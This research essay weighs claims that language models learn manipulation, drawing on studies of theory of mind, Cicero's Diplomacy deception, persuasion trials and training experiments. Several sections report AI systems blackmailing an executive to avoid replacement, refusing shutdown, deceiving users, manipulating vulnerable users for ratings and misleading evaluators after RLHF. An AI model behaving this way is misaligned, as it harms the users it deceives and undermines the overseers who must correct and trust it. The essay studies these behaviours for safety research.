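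Such a program would do well on common phrases and badly on anything new. Marcus accepts that models don't only look things up, and Morris and colleagues' measurements suggest that models can't store nearly enough text to work by lookup alone. In *The unreasonable effectiveness of pattern matching*, Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas (2026) gave models sentences in which nonsense words had replaced most of the content words. One model translated "He dwushed a ghanc zawk" as "He dragged a spare chair". No database contains the nonsense sentence, so the model had to use the grammar and whatever else the sentence preserved.

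Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas call this pattern matching, which shows that much of the disagreement is about words. Using patterns abstract enough to make sense of nonsense is at least part of what people ordinarily mean by understanding. Hinton overstates his case when he says that prediction requires understanding, since a program can complete common phrases without it. His claim is more plausible for very accurate prediction, where such shortcuts no longer work.

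Marcus has a better objection in *New interview with Geoff Hinton*, where he argues that similar outputs don't prove that two systems work in similar ways. Answering it requires looking inside a network.

### A game board inside a network

Kenneth Li and colleagues did this in *Emergent World Representations* (2022), using the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares. Each new disc has to trap a line of the opponent's discs, which then change color, so a player can't tell which moves are legal without knowing what is on the board.

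The researchers trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves, each written as a list of squares. They did not give the network the rules or a picture of the board, or tell it that there was a board. After training, its preferred next move was illegal only 0.01 percent of the time, compared with 93 percent before. It had not simply memorized games. Another network, trained without any games that began with one of the four possible opening moves, made illegal choices in 0.02 percent of cases when tested on the missing games.

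To find out whether the network kept track of the board, Li and colleagues used a *probe*, a second, much smaller network that tries to read information from the first. At each layer, Othello-GPT represents the game so far as a list of 512 numbers, x. For each square, the probe computes

probabilities of black, white and empty = softmax(W₁ × ReLU(W₂ × x))

Here W₁ and W₂ are the probe's own weights, ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and softmax turns the results into probabilities that add up to 1. The best probe misclassified about 1.7 percent of squares. A good probe might compute the board by itself, so the researchers also trained probes on a network with random weights. Those probes misclassified about 26 percent of squares, so most of the computation behind the best probe's accuracy took place in Othello-GPT.

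The network might still have represented the board without using that representation to predict moves. To test this, the researchers changed the numbers inside the network mid-game until the probe's output showed a different color for one disc, then compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions had an average of 0.12 errors per position, against 2.68 without the change. The method also worked for boards that no legal game could produce.

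Neel Nanda and colleagues found in 2023 that the representation was simpler than Li's team had thought. A probe without the ReLU step had done badly at distinguishing black discs from white, but it did well at distinguishing the current player's discs from the opponent's.

Othello-GPT is strong evidence against "That is all", because a network trained only to predict the next item in a list can build a model of whatever produced the list and use that model. It is weaker evidence against Bender and Koller, who could say that the network has never seen a disc. Othello is also an unusually favorable test case, with exact rules, 64 squares and as many examples as the researchers wanted.

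In 2024, Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained networks on directions for taxi rides in New York, and the networks gave almost perfect directions. But the street map implied by their predictions contained streets that couldn't exist. When the researchers closed 1 percent of the streets, accuracy fell from nearly 100 percent to 67 percent. A network can thus predict well with an internal model that is partly wrong, and the mistakes may appear only when something changes. A manipulator who relied on a similarly flawed model of a person would do well until that person said something unexpected.

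### Sally, Sam and the transparent bag

Manipulating someone requires a model of their mind, and Big Technology reports that Hinton believes today's systems already understand us. Psychologists test whether children can model other minds with *false-belief tasks*. In one, Sally puts her marble in a basket and leaves, and someone moves it to a box. A child who says that Sally will look in the basket can distinguish what Sally believes from what is true. Most children pass at around age four or five.

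Michal Kosinski, a psychologist at Stanford, wrote 40 new tasks so that models could not have seen them in training. In one, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate". She has never seen the bag before and can't see inside it. Each task came in eight versions, some of which gave the character a true belief, for instance because the label was correct. A model had to answer all 16 questions about the versions correctly to get credit for the task. In the paper published in 2024, GPT-3.5 solved 20 percent of the tasks and GPT-4 solved 75 percent, about as many as six-year-olds in earlier studies.

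In 2023, Tomer Ullman of Harvard made small changes to tasks from Kosinski's first draft and showed how easily such results could mislead. In one task, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". When Ullman made the bag transparent, so that Sam could see the popcorn, GPT-3.5 still answered that she believed it was chocolate. It made the same mistake when Sam couldn't read, and when she had filled the bag herself. The model had apparently learned what usually happens in stories about misleading labels, and using new names and objects had not removed that cue.

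James Strachan and colleagues (2024) gave a wider range of tests to GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Meta's Llama 2 and 1,907 people. GPT-4 matched or beat people on false beliefs, irony, hints and stories about lies and misunderstandings, but did worse on faux pas. In one story, a woman tells a friend who has just moved and bought new curtains that the curtains are horrible. GPT-4 identified the remark as hurtful but gave no definite answer on whether the woman knew the curtains were new. When the researchers asked which was more likely, it answered correctly, so it could make the inference but its first answer was too cautious. Llama 2 scored higher than people on faux pas, but only because it tended to answer that the speaker didn't know, whatever the story.

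Models that reason at length before answering do much better on false-belief tests, but their results can also be misleading. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026) reproduces an earlier paper's scores on reworded versions of the Sally stories, including some in which the character sees the object move and so has a true belief.

| Model | False-belief stories correct | True-belief stories correct |
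|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38.5% | 80.5% |
| o3-mini, little reasoning | 62.5% | 65.5% |
| o3-mini, much reasoning | 99.5% | 28.5% |
| o1-preview | 100% | 36% |

A program that assumed every character was mistaken would score 100 percent in the first column and 0 in the second. With more reasoning, o3-mini's scores moved toward that pattern, but their average hardly changed. Ambiguous stories may explain some of the errors, but o1-preview would have scored 100 percent on a test that used only false beliefs.

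These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer benchmarks test more than predictions about Sally. *MuSeToM* (2026) tests whether a model can tell when another agent should change its belief and what that agent should believe instead. *EnactToM* (2026) compares direct questions about agents' beliefs with tasks that require acting on the answers. Several models did substantially better on the questions than on the tasks, so a high score on Sally stories may be weak evidence of how well a model would handle a real person.

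### Persuading a perfectly rational bot

A con man has to change what his victim believes, which is harder than predicting it. *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) uses a game called MindGames to test whether models can do this. A persuader wants a target to choose a particular one of three policy proposals. Each proposal affects three things, such as the safety of AI, the speed of its development and public trust in it. The persuader knows all nine effects, while the target knows only five and may have different priorities from the persuader.

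Suppose the persuader wants proposal A, and the target prefers C and dislikes fast development. The persuader can win by revealing that A slows development and C speeds it up. But B also slows development, and it increases public trust, which the target likes. If the persuader reveals everything, the target chooses B. The game doesn't allow lies, so the persuader has to choose which true facts to leave out.

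The target was a bot that always chose the proposal it valued most given the facts it had, so flattery and eloquence had no effect. The persuader could see what the bot knew and wanted in the "revealed" condition but had to ask in the "hidden" condition. The bot answered questions honestly but volunteered nothing. Persuaders who revealed facts at random would win about 7.5 percent of games, and the researchers used 10 percent as a generous estimate of chance performance.

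When players could see the bot's knowledge and preferences, o1-preview won 78 percent of games and people won 22 percent. When this information was hidden, people won 29 percent, while o1-preview did significantly worse than people and not reliably better than chance. People asked about all of the bot's knowledge and preferences in about 40 percent of games, and no model did so in more than 23 percent.

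Results varied widely around the human average, as some of the 124 participants never won and others won every time. The average is also an easy standard to meet. A model that doesn't ask questions may still be able to use the answers, as the revealed condition shows, and developers could probably train it to ask.

*Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) reports a repeat of the experiment with o3, a stronger OpenAI model from 2025. Against the bot, o3 again did very well when the target's mental states were revealed to it and no better than chance when they were hidden. The researchers then replaced the bot with people, who played the bot's role in one experiment and could act on their own opinions in another. In both, o3 was more persuasive than human persuaders, although the difference was statistically significant only in the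 revealed conditions.

The researchers conclude that a model can persuade people without planning around what they think, for instance through good rhetoric, and that o3 excels at this. Hinton's account joins these two abilities, but a model may have learned from novels how persuasive people talk without learning to work out what a particular listener believes. Marcus took a similar view in his comments on the CBS interview. He agreed with Hinton about manipulation but denied that models understand Machiavelli. "They don't have to", he wrote, "if they parrot the right bits of text." Doubts about whether models understand are therefore little reason to think they can't manipulate people. Larger trials better measure how persuasive models are.

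### Lying to a burglar

On the CBMM panel, Hassabis asked how researchers could define deception so that they could test for it rigorously. Thilo Hagendorff of the University of Stuttgart tried to do so in *Deception abilities emerged in large language models* (2024). In one of his scenarios, a burglar wants the more valuable of two objects in a house and asks the model which room it is in. The model can send him to the right room or the wrong one. GPT-4 chose the deceptive answer in 99.16 percent of simple cases like this, while early models showed no such ability.

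In a harder version, the burglar expects a lie and will do the opposite of what he hears, so telling him the truth misleads him. GPT-4 answered correctly in 71.46 percent of cases when it reasoned step by step. Hagendorff did not give the tasks to people for comparison, but most adults would find the simple version easy.

The tests show that GPT-4 could work out which statement would produce a false belief, but not that it tended to lie, because most people would also lie to a burglar and the model had only two answers to choose from. Hagendorff did find that a preamble of a few sentences describing the model as a master of devious schemes made it more deceptive in situations that didn't call for deception. This doesn't show whether the model learned the behavior in pretraining or later.

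The MACHIAVELLI benchmark tests what systems do when deception is one option among many. Alexander Pan and colleagues (2023) collected 134 text adventures in which the player reads a scene and chooses what to do next. The games contain more than half a million scenes, which GPT-4 labeled for deception, manipulation, harm to others and gains in power. A system's score shows both how well it achieved the game's goals and what it did along the way.

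The researchers compared systems with a player that chose at random, not with people. A program trained by trial and error to maximize points behaved less morally than the random player and sought more power. Language models told to behave ethically did less harm but usually scored fewer points. These results fit Hinton's claim that control and manipulation are useful for many goals, but the games' writers decided which actions earned points, for example by writing a story in which a courtier rises through intrigue. The systems also picked from a list of actions, so the benchmark measures their willingness to manipulate but gives little evidence of whether they could devise a manipulation themselves.

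### Cicero's promises

In the board game Diplomacy, seven players, each in charge of a European power before the First World War, negotiate in private and then reveal their moves simultaneously. They can promise anything, and the rules don't require them to keep their word. In 2022 Meta's researchers reported in *Science* that their program Cicero had played 40 games against 82 people in an anonymous online league. It averaged 25.8 percent of the available score, compared with 12.4 percent for its opponents, and ranked in the top tenth of those who played more than one game. It sent 5,277 messages, and none of the replies suggested that anyone had recognized it as a program.

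Cicero combined a language model with a planner. The planner estimated how much each possible move would help Cicero, and also how likely a human player would be to make it. It then chose according to

probability of move a ∝ τ(a) × e^(Q(a)/λ)

where τ(a) is the human probability, Q(a) is the expected score, and λ sets how closely Cicero imitates people. To use invented numbers, suppose human players in some position support their ally 80 percent of the time and attack him 20 percent of the time, and an attack would raise the expected score by 0.1. If λ is 0.1, Cicero attacks with a probability of 40 percent. If λ is 0.05, the probability is 65 percent.

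Cicero's language model, which had 2.7 billion weights, learned from nearly 13 million messages that people had sent in about 40,000 earlier games. Meta's researchers wanted Cicero to be mostly honest, so they taught it how messages relate to moves using examples in which players had meant what they said. During play, Cicero based each message on the moves it was planning, and filters removed messages that didn't fit the plan. The researchers described Cicero as largely honest and helpful to the players it talked to.

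Peter Park and colleagues (2024) disputed this in *AI deception*, a survey of cases in which AI systems had misled people. In one game, Cicero played France and agreed with Germany to move against England in the North Sea. It then promised to support England if anyone invaded there, and told Germany that England believed the promise. In another game, Cicero went offline for ten minutes. When a player asked where it had been, it said it had been on the phone with its girlfriend.

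Some broken promises fit the designers' account. Cicero recalculated its plan after each message, so it could promise support it planned to give, then attack a few minutes later because the position had changed. The formula gives no value to keeping a promise. Recalculation doesn't explain the broken promise to England, since Cicero had arranged the attack before it offered protection. The planner had no use for the excuse about a girlfriend, which the language model probably produced because players often write such things when they have been away. That supports Hinton's view that models pick up falsehoods from human text, though in this case the model was imitating players rather than scheming.

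Cicero's rank is also weaker evidence of skill at manipulation than it seems. Wichayaporn Wongkamjan and colleagues (2024) ran two dozen more games, in which people played for over 200 hours in total, and analyzed the messages separately from the moves. Cicero consistently outplayed its opponents but had difficulty deceiving and persuading them. It won mainly because its planner was better at tactics.

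## Training experiments: does manipulation come from the text or from later training?

Cicero's excuse about its girlfriend is fairly easy to explain because its designers knew which messages it had learned from. A chatbot learns from far more text and then goes through post-training. If it flatters a lonely user into staying for another hour, it may have learned to do so from novels, later training may have rewarded flattery, or it may have worked out the tactic from an instruction to keep users talking. A test of its behavior would give the same result in each case.

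Researchers can learn more by training two models that differ in one part of their data and comparing them. Such comparisons can also separate skill at manipulation from the inclination to manipulate. Hinton's claim about predicting text is about the skill, and the inclination could come from somewhere else.

### Tracing an answer to its sources

Retraining a large model without each suspect passage would cost far too much. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, instead estimated what would happen if a model trained on a passage once more. The method compares the passage's gradient with that of the answer under study. The influence of the passage on the answer is approximately

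influence = g_answer · (G + λI)⁻¹ g_passage

Here G is a matrix that describes how sensitive the model's outputs are to its weights, I is the identity matrix, and λ is a small number that keeps the calculation stable. Influence is high when learning the passage would also make the answer more likely. G has a row and a column for every weight, so the researchers approximated it.

They applied the method to an early Anthropic assistant. When a user asked it to consent to being shut down, it refused and wrote that it enjoyed living and learning. For a model with 52 billion weights, the training passage that most influenced this answer was a science-fiction scene in which the computer Hal counts down to an engine firing while the crew prepares to leave it behind. Another influential passage described a man nearly dead from thirst in a desert, facing a snake. For a model with 810 million weights,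 the top passages, including one about Anglican bishops after the American Revolution, shared only words such as "continue" and "existing" with the answer.

In two other conversations, the assistant planned to make paperclips until resources ran out and described a goal of gaining power. The passages that most influenced these answers were almost all articles about the dangers of AI. In one of them, a robot sent to fetch coffee would have reason to disable its off switch, which is close to Hinton's argument about subgoals.

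Grosse and colleagues found no near-copies of the answers in the training text, so the large model seems to have imitated a theme instead of repeating sentences. They regard this as weak evidence that the assistant was playing a role and had not arrived at self-preservation by planning. But a model could learn to plan from many passages, none of which would stand out. The researchers also searched only part of the training text, and they calculated influence on the pretrained model, although the answers came from a model with further training.

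The desert story matters for Hinton's argument because it contains no AI. A model can apparently learn to write as if it wants to survive by training on stories about people who want to survive. This helps explain why a model might resist shutdown, or at least talk as if it would, but it explains little about how a model learns to deceive.

### Changing how the text portrays AI

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained four models from scratch on different text and compared them. Each model had 6.9 billion weights. The first learned from ordinary web text. For the second, the researchers removed most text about AI and hostile descriptions of other nonhuman minds, about 9 percent of the pretraining data. The third and fourth learned from ordinary text plus invented documents, which made up about 1 percent of the data. These documents showed AI systems behaving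 badly for the third model and well for the fourth.

The researchers then told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it thousands of dilemmas, each with two possible actions. In one, the AI is designing its successor and can make it either faithful to the developers' goals or loyal to the AI's own goals while appearing faithful. The invented documents covered situations like those in some of the dilemmas but not others.

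| Pretraining text | Bad choices, situations covered by the documents | Bad choices, other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Choosing at random would give 50 percent, so the model trained on ordinary text had only a slight preference for good behavior. Adding stories about bad AI changed little, while adding stories about good AI helped much more. Removing text about AI also helped, but the filter removed neutral and favorable passages as well as sinister ones, so we can't tell from this result which of them did the harm.

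All four models then went through the same post-training, but the effect of pretraining persisted. With an added instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model pretrained on ordinary text still chose badly 34 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent for the one pretrained on text about good AI. Surprisingly, the model pretrained on extra stories about bad AI now did better than the one pretrained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that post-training may suppress a behavior more easily if pretraining included many examples of it.

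These models were far less capable than current chatbots, the researchers trained each version only once, and choosing between two written options is much simpler than acting. Still, the experiment is the most direct evidence that pretraining text affects a model's inclinations. It doesn't test Hinton's claim about skill, because the researchers filtered text about AI, and all four models could still learn from novels, sales pitches and quarrels in which people manipulate one another.

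### Removing an ability

Filtering can remove an ability if the ability depends on specialized knowledge. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested whether filtering could keep models from learning biology that might help someone make a weapon. The strictest filter discarded every document that contained at least two terms from a list, about 8 percent of the pretraining documents. The filtered models did badly on questions about this kind of biology, and their general abilities did not suffer. They were also highly resistant to being taught the subject through further training on up to 300 million tokens of text. But they could use the missing information when the researchers put it in their context.

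Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed medical text from the training data, down to single tokens within documents. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion weights, scored about as well as guessing on two sets of medical exam questions and showed no noticeable loss in other subjects. It predicted medical text only as well as a model trained on unfiltered data with one seven-thousandth of the computation. Filtering had a stronger effect on larger models, which suggests that a more capable model would not work out the missing medical knowledge.

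As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published the equivalent experiment for manipulation, in which researchers would filter manipulative text out of the pretraining data and measure how well the resulting model manipulates people. This would be the most direct test of Hinton's claim that models learn manipulation from human text.

The experiment would be hard to do well. A filter can look for virology's specialized vocabulary, but "I thought you cared about me" contains no such word, and it may be manipulative or sincere. A better filter might judge whole conversations, but it would have to remove large parts of fiction, advertising and politics. The model might then be unable to recognize a fraud or warn its victim. A little leftover text might also be enough for the model to learn manipulation. Rathi and Radford mention that GPT-2 picked up some basic French from phrases scattered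 through English documents. And a user could give the filtered model a manual of manipulation, as O'Brien's team gave their filtered model the biology it was missing.

The filtering studies make Hinton's account plausible, since they show that models get at least some abilities from text on the relevant subject. But manipulation may depend less than those abilities on any particular kind of text. A model that has learned from honest conversations what people fear, want and believe might work out how to exploit them. If so, removing every example of manipulation from the data could leave much of the skill in place.

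### Learning to please users and raters

Post-training can produce manipulation even when nobody has asked for it. For *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained small chatbots to get good ratings from users simulated by another language model. Some of these users were easy to manipulate and rewarded the chatbots for it, and the chatbots learned to exploit them. One told a recovering addict to take methamphetamine to get through his working week, and others claimed to have made bookings that had failed.

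When only 2 percent of the users were vulnerable, the chatbots learned to recognize them and behaved normally with nearly everyone else. Training can favor this because a chatbot may score highest by manipulating only the users who reward it. To use invented numbers, vulnerable users might give a manipulative reply 10 points and other users might give it 1, while everyone gives a helpful reply 5.

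| Who gets the manipulative reply | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 5.00 |
| Everyone | 1.18 |
| Only the vulnerable 2 percent | 5.10 |

Targeting raises ratings only slightly, but training makes higher-rated behavior more likely, so a model can learn to tell the two groups apart. A developer who checks a random sample of conversations would rarely see the problem. Williams and colleagues tried adding safety training and using another model to screen out harmful conversations. This helped in some cases, but in others the manipulation became subtler.

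The users were simulated and their susceptibility to manipulation was built in, so the experiment does not show that real people would respond the same way. But it shows that rewarding a model for approval can teach it whom to manipulate and make it more likely to do so. The chatbots had presumably learned about addiction and false reassurance in pretraining, but the ratings taught them when to use that knowledge.

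Jiaxin Wen and colleagues (2024) tested real people in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a model to produce answers that people are likely to prefer. The researchers trained one model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs, then gave people three to ten minutes to judge whether an answer was correct.

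After the training, people approved more answers, although the answers were no more likely to be right. The share of wrong answers they accepted rose by 24 percentage points for the questions and 18 for the programs. The question-answering model got better at selecting or inventing evidence and at building consistent arguments for false conclusions. The programming model wrote programs that passed the simple checks people tended to try but failed more thorough ones.

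Post-training increased the models' skill at misleading people as well as their inclination to do it. This can count as deception, because people's false beliefs earned the models a higher reward. The models were small, and people with more time would have caught more of the errors. But the result means Hinton's explanation is incomplete. Even if a model learned nothing about manipulation from novels, developers could teach it some by rewarding answers that look right to a hurried judge. Controlled trials have also found that post-training can make models more persuasive.

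### From insecure code to general malice

Post-training on a narrow subject can change how a model behaves on unrelated ones. Jan Betley and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote computer code with security flaws without warning the user. On a selected set of questions unrelated to code, the trained model gave malicious or otherwise disturbing answers about 20 percent of the time, saying, for example, that AI should enslave people. The original GPT-4o almost never gave such answers. The researchers called the effect *emergent misalignment*.

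The same flawed code had no such effect when the users in the examples asked for it, for instance to teach a security class. So the model responded to what the examples implied about the assistant, not just to the code. An assistant that secretly harms its users is a familiar kind of character, and a model can fit the examples by becoming more like that character in general.

Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) found evidence for this explanation in a pattern of internal activity that became stronger in models with emergent misalignment. Suppressing the pattern made the models behave better. In pretraining text, it was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. This suggests that models learn to represent such characters during pretraining, and that a small amount of further training can make them act like one.

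Tice and colleagues found that adding stories about good AI to models' pretraining data did not make them more resistant to the effects of similar harmful training. Rewards can produce the same effect without any deliberately harmful examples. When Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) let a model learn to cheat on programming tasks, it also became more willing to sabotage work and fake good behavior. When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable, it still cheated, but the wider effects mostly disappeared.

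### Why Claude resorted to blackmail

Text and later training are both among the proposed explanations for the results of a well-known test that Anthropic published in 2025. In the version that Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment* describes most fully, a model plays Alex, an AI agent that oversees a company's email and has instructions to serve American interests. It learns that an executive named Kyle is having an affair and will replace it that afternoon with a system that has the opposite goals. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed him in 96 percent of runs, GPT-4.1 in 80 percent and GPT-4o in 15 percent. Llama 4 Maverick blackmailed him only after the researchers added to the prompt.

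The test measures a model's inclination to blackmail more than its skill, because the emails supply the secret, the victim and the deadline. They also imply that honest appeals to Kyle have failed and that nobody above him is available. Anthropic deliberately closed off the alternatives, and it reports that models generally preferred ethical methods when they had them. The blackmail rates therefore describe behavior under these constraints and can't be used to predict how often models would blackmail anyone in ordinary use.

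*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, May 2026) gave Anthropic's account of the cause. The researchers concluded that post-training was mostly failing to prevent such behavior, rather than rewarding it by accident. Claude 4's safety training had consisted almost entirely of conversations in which the model had no tools. When given an email account and a dramatic plot, Claude fell back on what it had learned in pretraining about how an AI behaves in such a story. The researchers think it "most likely" learned this from science fiction. Anthropic was less cautious on X, where, according to Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*, it blamed "internet text that portrays AI as evil".

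Several results fit this account. In a related test, Claude behaved worse when the AI in the story had another name, as if its safety training applied mainly to the character called Claude. Training on invented stories about admirable AI reduced misbehavior, even though the stories were not about blackmail. Training on a larger set of such stories and documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow reduced the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent. The improvement lasted through further training with rewards.

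These results don't show that science fiction was the cause, because good stories could correct a tendency that came from somewhere else. Kutasov and colleagues did not remove the sinister stories and retrain the model. They also argue that rewards did not cause the misbehavior, because it kept falling during training with rewards. But that training used only tasks aimed at harmless behavior, so it provides little evidence about the effect of rewards for coding and other work, where MacDiarmid's team found problems. Tice's filtering experiment gives the fiction account some independent support, though in much smaller models.

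Post-training was able to stop the blackmail. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22 percent of the time, averaged across three such tests. Training on examples in which the assistant resisted similar temptations reduced this to 15 percent, and training on examples in which it also explained its values reduced it to 3 percent. Examples of the assistant giving thoughtful advice to users who faced ethical dilemmas worked equally well with a tenth as much text.

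The retrained model still knew how blackmail works but was less inclined to use it. In one transcript, it listed threatening to expose Kyle's affair as an option, noted that the evidence could destroy his marriage, and rejected the idea as manipulative.

Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter account of the same work, reports that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has blackmailed anyone in this test. Newer models may have learned about the published test from their training data, which weakens this evidence. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) still found other kinds of misbehavior in recent models from several developers, although they were searching for situations that would produce it.

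### LeCun and the wish to dominate

LeCun objects that none of this follows from intelligence. In *Scientific American* in 2019, he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that evolution gave people and other social animals a drive for dominance because it helped them survive and reproduce. They argued that intelligence is a separate trait, so engineers can build an intelligent system without giving it that drive.

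The experiments support him on this point. Tice and colleagues cut the rate of bad choices from 45 to 9 percent by altering 1 percent of the training text, with only slight changes in the models' general abilities. Blackmail rates among leading models ranged from 0 to 96 percent, and the rate was zero for later, more capable Claude models. No model misbehaved in the control condition, where it faced neither replacement nor a conflict over goals. These differences would be hard to explain if intelligence by itself produced a wish to dominate.

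But LeCun's argument is less reassuring than it seems. A language model did not evolve, but it learns from the writing of people who did, and that writing is full of rivalry, fear of death and revenge. The man in the desert had evolved to want to live, and a story about him made a model more likely to object to being shut down. Engineers did not have to build in this tendency, and to avoid it they would have had to keep it out or train it away.

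Anthropic's conditions also help separate imitation from Hinton's argument about subgoals. Some models misbehaved when the company's plans conflicted with their assigned goal, though nobody threatened to replace them. Hinton's argument predicts this, because the harmful act served the goal. Others had no special goal to protect but misbehaved when they faced replacement by a better system with the same priorities. More control would have gained them little, so imitation of characters who want to survive explains their behavior more naturally. LeCun is probably right that good training can weaken both tendencies, but the original results show that standard safety training in 2025 had not done so reliably.

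A system can also do harm without any wish to dominate. Egan (2026), in *Godfather of AI*, quotes the computer scientist Ben Goertzel on AI agents that had broken out of their test environments that summer: "These models are not evil. They're amoral." In his view, the agents were only trying to complete their goals. Hinton told Egan that he expects systems to have "more and more complex intentions" as they get smarter. The training experiments can't settle whether he is right, because they mostly compared models of similar ability that had learned from different data.

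### What a model should read

Hinton now treats the choice of training text as part of the solution. At a conference in New York in May 2026, he asked, "Would you teach your child to read on the diaries of serial killers?" and answered, "Probably not" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *The ‘godfather of AI’ says we’re not just creating new beings*).

The experiments support his claim that what a model reads matters, but they give more support to adding good text than to removing bad text. In Tice's study, good examples reduced bad choices far more than filtering did. Many of those examples describe an AI that considers a harmful action and decides against it, so the model learns about the action and the refusal together. Other researchers have found that including some toxic text in pretraining makes a model easier to train to behave well. However, Rathi and Radford's models, which had seen hardly any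 medical text, learned to refuse medical questions better than ordinary models did.

Marcus objected to another part of Hinton's talk, where Hinton described AI systems as beings. Lichtenberg quotes Marcus's reply that researchers are creating "interactive fiction", trained to predict the language of actual beings. That description fits the blackmail results fairly well, but the choice of training text is just as important if the model is only continuing a story about a threatened AI, because a model that controls an email account can still send the executive a real threat.

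## Controlled trials of AI persuasion on people

In experiments with up to tens of thousands of participants, researchers have measured how often AI systems change what people believe or do. Most of these experiments measure persuasion, and only a few test manipulation.

### How to read a persuasion trial

In a typical trial, a participant rates her agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100. A computer then randomly assigns her to chat with an AI system that argues for the statement, with a person who argues for it, or, in the control group, with an AI system about something unrelated. Afterward she rates her agreement again.

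Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, so if their final ratings differ by more than chance would explain, the conversations must have caused the difference. The control group shows how far ratings drift without any argument. The human group shows whether the AI system is unusually persuasive or anyone could have done as well.

If the control group's average rating ends at 50 and the AI group's at 60, the effect is 10 percentage points. Everyone in the AI group may have moved by 10 points, or a fifth of them may have moved by 50 and the rest not at all, so the effect doesn't mean that 10 percent of people changed their minds.

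### From conspiracy theories to paid persuaders

Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand published an influential early trial in *Science* in 2024. Participants described a conspiracy theory they believed and why, and GPT-4 responded to their reasons with evidence. Belief fell by about a fifth on average, and the effect was still there two months later. This surprised many psychologists, who had thought that such beliefs meet emotional needs and are hard to change with facts. In 2026 Costello and colleagues reported that models can also talk people into conspiracy theories.

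In *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (2024), Francesco Salvi and colleagues had 820 people debate either another person or GPT-4. Some opponents also received personal information about the participant, such as age and political affiliation. When GPT-4 had this information, the odds that participants would move toward their opponent's view were 82 percent higher than in debates between people, though the true increase could be anywhere from 26 to 161 percent. At the 82 percent estimate, if a human opponent succeeded half the time, GPT-4 would succeed about 64 percent of the time. Without the information, GPT-4's advantage over human opponents was small enough to be due to chance.

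Other early trials found AI systems no more persuasive than people, or less persuasive. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025), which pooled such studies, attributes much of the disagreement between their results to differences in context. Many of the studies also gave the human persuaders little reason to try hard.

In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) gave participants a ten-question quiz with two possible answers to each question and paid them for correct answers. Some participants had an adviser, either a person or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, who argued for the right answer on some questions and the wrong answer on others. The human advisers earned money when participants followed their advice.

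| Adviser | Correct answers when the adviser argued for the right answer | Correct answers when the adviser argued for the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 70% |
| Paid person | 78% | 62% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82% | 55% |

Claude helped people more than the human advisers did when it argued for the truth, and harmed them more when it argued for a falsehood. In a follow-up, DeepSeek v3 was no more persuasive than humans overall, but it was better at misleading people.

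On the first quiz question, participants followed Claude's advice about 13 percentage points more often than a person's, but the gap narrowed by about a point with each question. The decline came mainly from questions on which Claude argued for the wrong answer. When participants stayed confident of the right answer despite Claude's arguments, the share of its later advice that they followed fell from 73 to 61 percent. The same experience with a human adviser made no detectable difference. People apparently learned to distrust an AI they had caught misleading them, which makes it harder for such a system to deceive the same person repeatedly.

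### What makes a model persuasive

The largest set of trials tested Hinton's assumption that greater intelligence makes an AI more persuasive. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, published in *Science* in 2025, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 British adults talk with one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. They varied the models' size, training and instructions to estimate how much each contributed to persuasion.

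| Change | Added persuasion, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computation in pretraining | 1.6 |
| Information about the participant | 0.4 |
| Instruction to use facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Reward model that picks the replies, for open models | 2.3 |
| Reward model that picks the replies, for leading companies' models | 0.6 |
| Newer post-training of GPT-4o | 3.5 |

Larger models were more persuasive, as Hinton's argument implies, but the gain was modest. If that trend held, a model trained with a hundred times the computation of the largest one available would be only 3.2 points more persuasive. Two versions of GPT-4o that were probably the same size differed by more than that. Among models that companies had post-trained differently, there was no reliable relation between size and persuasiveness. Computation is also a rough measure of intelligence, so the result is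 better evidence of how much persuasiveness a larger model will gain than of how much a more intelligent one will.

Personal information mattered much less than in Salvi's debates. It never added more than one point, whether the researchers put it in the model's instructions or used it in training.

The reward model was a second AI system, which learned from earlier conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn the chatbot wrote at least 12 possible replies, and the participant saw the one predicted to change their mind most. This raised the persuasive effect of a model with only 8 billion weights from about 6 to 9 points, which made it at least as persuasive as the 2024 version of GPT-4o. A small organization could therefore build a highly persuasive system. Training models to imitate about 9,000 successful conversations had no detectable effect on their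 persuasiveness.

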